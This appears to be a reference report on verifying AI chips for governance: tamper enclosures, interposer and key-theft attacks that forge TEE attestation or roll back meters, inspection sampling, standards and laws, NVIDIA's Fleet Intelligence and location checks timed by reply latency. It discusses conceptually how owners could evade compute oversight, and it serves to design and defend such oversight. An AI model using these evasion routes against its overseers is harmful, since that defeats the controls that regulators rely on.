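An enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering could protect against the attacks that chip makers exclude. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that AMD has announced a family of chips with a second piece of silicon bonded to the back. This second piece senses physical attacks and prevents the chip from starting if someone tampers with it or removes it. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. These are specialised chips for markets such as defence and finance, not server processors or AI GPUs.

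A shield on the chip would probably not detect an interposer, which touches only the memory module and its socket. The shield would have to enclose the memory too, and preferably the whole server. For some older chips, AMD similarly recommends that customers at high risk consider enclosures that respond to tampering.

Maintenance is then a problem, because memory modules fail and somebody has to open the box to replace them. If opening it erases the keys, an inspector has to recertify the server after each repair. If the enclosure only shows evidence that it was opened, the owner may use an altered machine for months before the regulator inspects it. As with flexHEGs, evidence alone would not deter a state that plans to leave a treaty.

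Another approach is to prove that a chip is in a guarded building. Since TEE.fail, several blockchain services have begun to check that a processor belongs to a known cloud company, or to accept only listed processors in secure places. A large cloud company is a reasonably neutral guard for these services. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold.

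A regulator cannot copy this unchanged, because proof that a server is in the owner's own data centre also shows that the owner can reach it. The location helps only if someone else controls access to the racks, or if seals and cameras record who opens them. Monthly visits would not be enough on their own, since an owner could install an interposer after one visit and remove it before the next.

### Sensors, stronger memory and several makers

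Power meters and network monitors do not depend on the chip's keys, so a stolen key does not corrupt them. Gloria Z argues that an operator would have to keep a false account consistent across all the signals. Training a model and ordinary use of it produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, but Gloria Z is unsure how much detail such measurements can give.

An example suggests that a single meter for the building would miss a lot. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use about 7 megawatts. If the owner diverts 100 GPUs, the change is at most:

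100 × 700 W = 70 kW, or 1% of the total

The meter could probably measure that difference, but the regulator would have to predict the honest load to within 1%, which is hard because normal work varies. Meters on each rack would make the difference easier to see, but they would need their own keys, clocks and seals because they would be in the owner's building.

Better memory protection would remove the weakness that interposers exploit. Intel's recent server processors already have an optional mode, called cryptographic integrity, that checks for altered data. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. It also stops part of DDRop. De Meulemeester and colleagues could read another customer's virtual machine only in the default mode, but in both modes they could forge the attestation report of a virtual machine they controlled. The stronger mode therefore protects cloud customers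 better, but it doesn't prevent the forgery that matters most to a regulator, whose main worry is the owner's own virtual machine.

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a way to protect the connection between the processor and its memory with less overhead. Its threat model covers attackers who read or alter data on that connection, but not attacks inside the processor or the memory chips. Because the design requires new hardware, it could help only future servers.

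Software can reduce some leaks sooner. A comment under Schneier's post quotes the TEE.fail researchers as suggesting that a changing 64-bit number be stored beside every 64 bits of data, so that equal values no longer look equal. This doubles the memory the data needs and would not stop DDRop from discarding an update.

Fully protecting a terabyte of memory may be too slow for cloud customers, but a governance component needs far less protected memory than an AI model does. A usage meter, a licence and a list of revoked keys might fit in a few kilobytes inside the chip, where no interposer can reach them. A safety filter would be harder to fit, because it has to process every answer and may itself be a large model.

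Using chips from several makers spreads the trust. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on manufacturers based in one country. A regulator could require two reports, signed by hardware from different companies, before accepting a result. If an owner had a 10% chance of forging each report, and the chances were independent, the chance of forging both would be:

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

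Weaknesses in different makers' chips are unlikely to be independent. Intel and AMD both left freshness out of their server memory encryption, and DDRop affects both, although SC Media describes the effect on AMD as more limited. Adding NVIDIA's attestation report did not help against TEE.fail either, because the link between the two reports depended on Intel's. Using chips from a second maker protects better against a stolen factory key or an order from one government than against a weakness the whole industry shares.

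### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can't open every server, but a random sample can be surprisingly powerful. Suppose the owner has altered 1% of the chips. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that 300 inspections find at least one altered chip is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.049 = 95.1%

If 1% of the chips are altered, about 300 inspections will find at least one with 95% probability, whether the fleet has 10,000 chips or a million. But a prohibited training run needs a certain number of altered chips, and that number is a smaller share of a larger fleet. If an owner needs only 100, they make up 1% of a fleet of 10,000 but 0.01% of a fleet of a million. Finding one in the larger fleet with the same probability would take about 30,000 inspections.

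The calculation also assumes that an inspector who examines an altered chip will recognise the alteration. If each altered chip has probability d of being recognised, the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × d)³⁰⁰

| Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

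A trained inspector who opens the server should have a good chance of seeing an interposer. But key theft leaves no visible trace once the owner has removed the equipment used for it, and opening the case would not reveal a circuit change made at the factory. A laboratory may have to destroy the chip to find such a change, and doing this to 300 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $9 million.

The inspectors also have to choose the sample themselves, from a complete list, and the owner must have no time to react. An owner with a dozen altered servers might be able to restore them all with an hour's warning. Seals help because they record a change even if the owner has since reversed it.

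### Hardware that outsiders can audit

In June 2026, Gloria Z argued that hardware auditability is the biggest problem for TEEs in AI governance. An attestation report is only as credible as the circuits that produced it, and outsiders cannot see how the manufacturer designed and made those circuits. If an auditor were admitted to the factory, outsiders would have to trust the auditor instead of the manufacturer. Gloria Z considers physical attacks and software flaws numerous but fixable with enough testing and effort.

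The attack research gives this argument some support. Schlüter and colleagues first wanted to study both Intel and AMD, but soon gave up on Intel because the relevant checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. They found their flaw in AMD's processors, for which they had documentation and an open-source reference implementation. The lack of a published Fabricked-style attack on Intel is therefore poor evidence that Intel is safe. StackWarp depended on an undocumented control setting in AMD's processors. Google's reviewers had to leave out one component of Intel's TDX because they did not have its source code.

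Interposer attacks are evidence that openness alone may not remove a weakness. Four years before Battering RAM, Intel stated publicly that its server memory encryption lacked replay protection. Anyone could have audited that decision, but the weakness stayed because cloud customers wanted large, fast memory. Openness would not have fixed it unless some buyer or regulator had also insisted on a different design. Such attacks may also be unfixable on servers that companies already own, since no update can repair their memory encryption.

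Auditability also doesn't settle who puts the keys into the chips. Gloria Z suggests physically unclonable functions, circuits that turn tiny manufacturing differences into a value unique to each chip. The factory would then not have to create and insert a secret, so it would have one less chance to keep a copy. Somebody would still have to record which values belong to genuine chips, and a dishonest record-keeper could add false ones.

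The largest gap probably depends on who is being checked. A company that buys its servers from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA has little influence over their circuits but complete access to their memory sockets, so a domestic regulator should worry first about interposers and stolen keys. Between states, the chip maker may be the greater concern. A government that hosts one could arrange a hidden change to the circuits or a false certificate without opening a server, so tamper seals would not reveal it.

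## Standards, certification and law up to December 2026

No certification scheme in force in December 2026 appears to require an AI system to run on a machine that provides all four guarantees: approved code, no rollback, secure time and remote attestation. Product-security standards cover some of these, but they are usually designed to protect a machine's owner from intruders. AI rules rely mostly on self-reporting by companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the EU AI Act, the American executive order of 2023 (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary testing arrangements, and finds that none of them includes an independent technical check on the amount of computing that developers declare. Under the EU act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk and its developer takes on extra duties, so a developer close to that figure has a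 reason to underreport.

### What the main texts require

Six of the relevant texts come from standards bodies and legislators. A seventh, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), proposes measures to protect AI laboratories from hostile states.

| Text | Operative words or subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-193 (2018) | "technical guidelines and recommendations" on firmware | Voluntary |
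| NIST SP 800-53, control SI-7 | "Employ integrity verification tools to detect unauthorized changes" | Binding on US federal agencies for moderate- and high-impact systems; voluntary for others |
| Common Criteria | Tests a product against stated security claims | Voluntary, unless a law or a buyer requires it |
| FIPS 140-3 | Tests the module that encrypts data and holds keys | Binding on US federal agencies that protect sensitive data with cryptography; voluntary for others |
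| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Protect programs against changes "not authorised by the user" | Binding on manufacturers; reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Binding on providers of high-risk AI systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | "Only authorized, cryptographically signed code executes" on the most sensitive AI chips | Voluntary draft |

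SP 800-193 comes closest to covering secure boot and rollback protection. It deals with signed updates, detection of altered firmware, recovery from damage, and the risk of reinstalling an old version with a known weakness. A manufacturer does not have to follow it unless a customer writes it into a contract.

SI-7 is one entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an agency can meet its basic form with software that only compares files with stored hashes. An enhancement, SI-7(9), covers the boot process, but it is in none of NIST's standard baselines, so an agency has to choose to add it. The agency also chooses which components SI-7 applies to, so one agency could comply by checking the firmware of its GPUs and another by checking only its office software.

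Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory tests a product against a list of security claims. The catalogue of possible claims includes "reliable time stamps" and the detection of replayed data, so a chip maker could probably have secure boot, anti-rollback, secure time and remote attestation covered in one evaluation. The certificate would cover the chip but not the AI system running on it. The maker also states assumptions about where and how the product will be used. If the maker assumes that the administrator is trustworthy and the room is locked, the certificate gives no assurance against attacks by the owner.

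Some products go through a more demanding evaluation. Laboratories that evaluate smart cards assume that the attacker has the card in hand. European law also requires Common Criteria certification for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been driving. A tachograph resembles a usage meter because it sits in the haulier's own vehicle and the haulier may profit from a false record. Some drivers still cheat by putting a magnet next to the motion sensor, which makes a certified device record a moving lorry as parked. The law therefore also requires seals and a workshop inspection at least every two years, and a regulator of AI chips would probably need similar measures.

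FIPS 140-3 has four levels, and the upper ones require protection against physical attack. But the standard applies only to the cryptographic module, so an owner might easily reset a usage meter stored outside the module, even if the module has the highest rating.

### European law and the hostile owner

The Cyber Resilience Act obliges a chip maker to protect firmware against changes "not authorised by the user", but the user of a licensed chip may be the company that wants to make the change. The clause protects that company from hackers, but it gives a regulator no basis for acting against a company that alters its own chips' firmware.

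Article 15 of the AI Act likewise requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. A company that weakens its own safety filter may breach other duties, but it is not an unauthorised third party. The article mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but not secure boot, version counters, clocks or attestation. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events", but does not require safeguards against a company replacing the log with an older copy.

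The duties for most listed uses were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a cybersecurity standard for Article 15 under the number prEN 18282. A company that follows a finished standard can be presumed to comply with the law, but only after the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. prEN 18282 would be a natural place for the four guarantees, at least for uses where the company operating the system has a motive to alter it.

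Most providers of AI systems that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk will assess those systems themselves, so the EU's compliance mark will often appear on systems that no outside body has examined. Outside auditors do certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard, but they certify how a company manages its AI work, not which version of a system is running on a particular chip.

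Since August 2025, developers of the largest general-purpose models have had a separate duty to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty mainly addresses theft and intrusion, as does the SL5 draft, which is far more detailed.

### The SL5 draft

"SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report on protecting AI models for security that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues picture an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their task force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from the leading laboratories, wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The first version of its overlay on SP 800-53, dated March 2026 and posted in May, therefore concentrates on what takes years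 to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. An overlay lists what a laboratory must do differently from the existing catalogue.

The draft isolates systems with direct access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in areas called Weight Enclaves. The AI chips in these enclaves need a root of trust, an identity provisioned in hardware, secure key storage, attestation, and tamper protection for their computing cores and memory. Encrypted links between buildings pass through two devices from different suppliers, each validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3. The draft's overview does not include rollback protection or trusted time among its key machine-security measures.

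Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips fall short, partly because NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the main processor's TEE and the makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Current chips also lack a defence against composition attacks, in which an attacker combines several authorised operations to leak data. For example, one approved program might copy part of a model into a shared buffer, and another might send the buffer's contents elsewhere. Attestation would accurately show approved code at both steps. The draft mentions Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that attests the order of tasks as well as the code. The draft also suggests an alternative, in which laboratories run only combined programs already checked for such leaks.

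The draft protects a laboratory from outsiders, and the laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility. A regulator who wanted to adopt the draft would have to change who does the accrediting. The network also has no outside connections, so a regulator could not send the chips there a nonce or renew their licences online. An inspector would have to carry the messages in and out, or work inside the building.

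### When a patch outruns the certificate

All these schemes have trouble with updates. Suppose a laboratory certifies firmware 4.0, and the regulator's verifier accepts only that version's hash. In May a researcher finds a security flaw. The manufacturer quickly releases 4.1 with a higher security version number (SVN), but even a one-line repair changes the hash, and the laboratory needs six months to examine the new version. Until then, the owner can run 4.0, which is certified but has a known flaw, or 4.1, which fixes the flaw but is not certified. Once the chip raises its minimum SVN, 4.0 will no longer start, and if the law allows only certified firmware, the chip has to stay idle until November.

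If the manufacturer publishes a release every three months, the laboratory never catches up. By the time the laboratory has finished with version 4.1, the manufacturer is releasing 4.3.

Other industries have met this problem, and their remedies differ mainly in who may approve a change:

| Remedy | Existing example | Main risk in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Examine only what changed | "Assurance continuity" under the Common Criteria | A small change can have a large effect, and the maker describes the change |
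| Certify the update process | UN Regulation No. 156 for vehicle software | A company approves its own changes |
| Approve a range of changes in advance | US change control plans for AI medical devices | Nobody can foresee every security flaw |
| Certify a small core separately | Smart cards, where laboratories evaluate the chip before the software on it | The core may rely on false inputs from uncertified software |

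UN Regulation No. 156 shows how certifying the process can work. A car maker needs a certificate for its update management system, valid for at most three years. It can then issue routine updates itself, but has to go back to the authority if an update affects something the authority approved, such as the brakes. The EU's version of the Common Criteria has a similar option for individual products. A maker can submit its patching procedure with the product and later use it for certain repairs, including fixes for critical vulnerabilities. The AI Act has a narrower exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider set out in the first assessment do not trigger a new one.

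Process certification suits a chip manufacturer better than an AI company. The manufacturer usually gains little from a weaker licence check, but an AI company that updates its own safety filter could use the process to approve its own exemption. An outside auditor would therefore have to examine at least the changes that affect what the filter blocks.

A workable combination might start with a small certified core that contains the licence check and the meter, so that most patches to the rest of the firmware leave the certificate valid. If the core has a flaw, an auditor could check the repair within days and sign its hash as a temporary reference value, which would lapse after, say, 90 days unless the laboratory confirmed the repair. If the laboratory rejected the repair on day 80, the owner could not return to version 4.0, so the manufacturer would need another repair ready. A regulator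 should therefore decide in advance who pays for urgent work and what chips may do in the meantime.

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

Lawmakers have come closest to requiring verifiable hardware in the dispute over chip location. The 2024 IAPS report *Location Verification for AI Chips* already stressed that location checks must work even when owners give false locations.

In early 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, planned a bill with two parts. He told Reuters that one would require rules for tracking chips and the other would stop chips from booting without a proper export licence. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, covered the tracking. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that Foster's bipartisan group of eight introduced a version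 in the House on 15 May.

According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act would apply to advanced chips in two export classes and would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill includes no way to switch off a smuggled chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, quotes a clause under which the act may not be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

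In late July 2025 China summoned NVIDIA's representatives over location tracking and alleged security risks in its H20 chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). NVIDIA denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that locating a chip by timing its replies requires neither. But a foreign buyer still has to trust whatever firmware NVIDIA signs later.

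In December 2025 NVIDIA announced the software it now calls Fleet Intelligence. TRT World reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in messages to servers run by NVIDIA. NVIDIA presented it as an optional, read-only tool for monitoring GPU health, and repeated that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware.

An open-source program on the customer's server sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA says the service checks each GPU's integrity daily or on demand, but supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. The service can list an H100, but without cryptographic proof that the chip is genuine. A daily check also leaves most of the day unobserved. An owner can remove the program, although the missing readings would then be a warning.

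The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which NVIDIA belongs, publicly opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA, 2026). CCIA and other industry groups had earlier asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with NIST before requiring it. In a letter that month, Senator Tom Cotton's office conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that enforcement needed new methods.

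The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act is looser than the original 2025 bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a security mechanism, which includes periodic on-site audits as well as software, firmware and hardware. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose a requirement, instead of 180 days, and the mechanism must work "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who has no legal training, rightly objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced.

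Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists "company attestations" among the options in the draft. These are statements by a company, not signed reports from a chip, so the government could comply with the act without using secure boot, anti-rollback, secure time or remote attestation.

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's CSET, assessed the alternatives and concluded that timed messages, backed by physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, were the most robust and feasible approach. CSET expected this approach to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warned that lawmakers had paid too little attention to its shortcomings. It recommended that companies first try different methods, and that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet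 Intelligence does not follow the second recommendation, because NVIDIA both runs the service and sells the chips.

### November and December 2026

The dispute over whether NVIDIA could implement the tracking measures narrowed in November, when Foster said the company's representatives had told him in technical discussions that it could, although they never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to a request for confirmation, according to Newsroom America, so the claim rests on Foster's account. A criminal investigation into suspected smuggling to China by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from NVIDIA, had meanwhile increased the political pressure.

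On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that customers will use it to show the Commerce Department which chips they have and where, and that NVIDIA will inspect sites after delivery. The company said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 2.5% of the nearly four million data-centre GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023 alone.

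This is a supplier's condition, not a law. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date and did not specify exactly how locations would be checked. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA disclosed no penalties.

A binding rule on a related problem took effect on 19 November. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Commerce Department now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. A location check cannot show whether a data centre has such customers, because a chip can be where its export licence requires while a banned company rents it over the internet. IAPS's *Near-Term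 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between checking a chip's location, its user and its use.

The Chip Security Act was still a bill in early December. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include it in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. In 2025, however, NVIDIA's lobbying helped to remove a different chip measure before the final vote.

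According to Infobae, Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before connecting. The bill would revive the second part of his original plan. Its chips would closely resemble the licensed chip in the earlier examples, so they would need all the same protections. A location check needs only a signed, timely reply, which the regulator's server can time.

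### What a 10-millisecond reply proves

A location check times the chip's signed reply to a nonce. The message travels both ways, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance = speed × round-trip time / 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, at the speed of light and at the lower speed of signals in ordinary optical fibre, this gives:

300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,000 km

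A regulator should treat 1,500 km as the proven bound, because it is a physical limit, and 1,000 km as a reasonable estimate for an ordinary connection. The lower figure assumes fibre all the way, but an owner could send signals faster by using radio for part of the route.

Suppose a chip is licensed for Malaysia and the server is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is roughly 2,000 km from the server, so light would need about 13 milliseconds for the round trip. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan. A server in Hanoi is much less useful because the Chinese border is less than 150 km away, so the reply would have to arrive in under a millisecond to rule out China.

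Time spent computing the signature weakens the bound. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km, so if the chip takes 50 milliseconds to sign, a total of 60 milliseconds proves only that it is within 9,000 km. The verifier could subtract the signing time, but only if it knew the shortest time the chip could need. Another solution is to leave the signature out of the timed exchange. The chip first commits to a secret number, then gives a very short answer that depends on the nonce and that number, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards.

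More servers would allow shorter distances. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. This is well above the earlier estimate of less than $1 million, but small compared with the value of the chips.

Servers cannot locate a chip that does not respond to them, however many are used. A smuggler could keep a chip offline, but so could an honest laboratory following the SL5 draft, so an inspector has to find out which is the case.

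### The four guarantees as testable requirements

The table below is this reference's synthesis, not the text of any standard or law. It assumes that the owner is the adversary and that testers buy sample chips anonymously so that the manufacturer cannot prepare them. The time limit and number of trials are illustrative.

| Guarantee | Requirement | Evidence | Test | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
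| Approved code starts | The chip shall run only firmware with a valid signature from an approved key, and the owner shall have no way to disable the check | Boot ROM code, fuse settings and a list of approved keys | Try to start unsigned firmware, firmware with one altered bit and firmware signed with a revoked key, then repeat while disturbing the supply voltage | A stolen signing key, an undiscovered boot ROM flaw, or an attack on approved firmware after start-up |
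| Old code and data cannot return | Within 30 days of a security fix, the chip shall refuse all firmware with a lower SVN; it shall always refuse superseded meter readings | A public list of SVNs and the flaws they fix, and the chip's signed minimum SVN | Reinstall the previous release; restore a copy of the storage after using part of a licence; cut the power at 1,000 random moments | An extracted root secret, or a bad update that the owner cannot reverse |
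| The machine knows the time | Without a fresh, signed date from the regulator, the chip shall do no more than a fixed amount of work, whatever its clock shows | The design of the clock and meter, and the maximum allowance the chip can hold | Disconnect the network, slow the clock, delay replies and restart repeatedly, then measure the total work done | Work done within the allowance after the regulator withdraws permission |
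| An outsider can verify all this | The chip shall sign the verifier's nonce, its measurements, its minimum SVN and its identity with a key registered to that chip | The certificate chain, the register of chips, and a reproducible build that links each hash to reviewed code | Replay an old report, relay a request to another chip, and load altered firmware; the verifier must reject each attempt | An extracted attestation key, a false certificate from the manufacturer, or a chip missing from the register |
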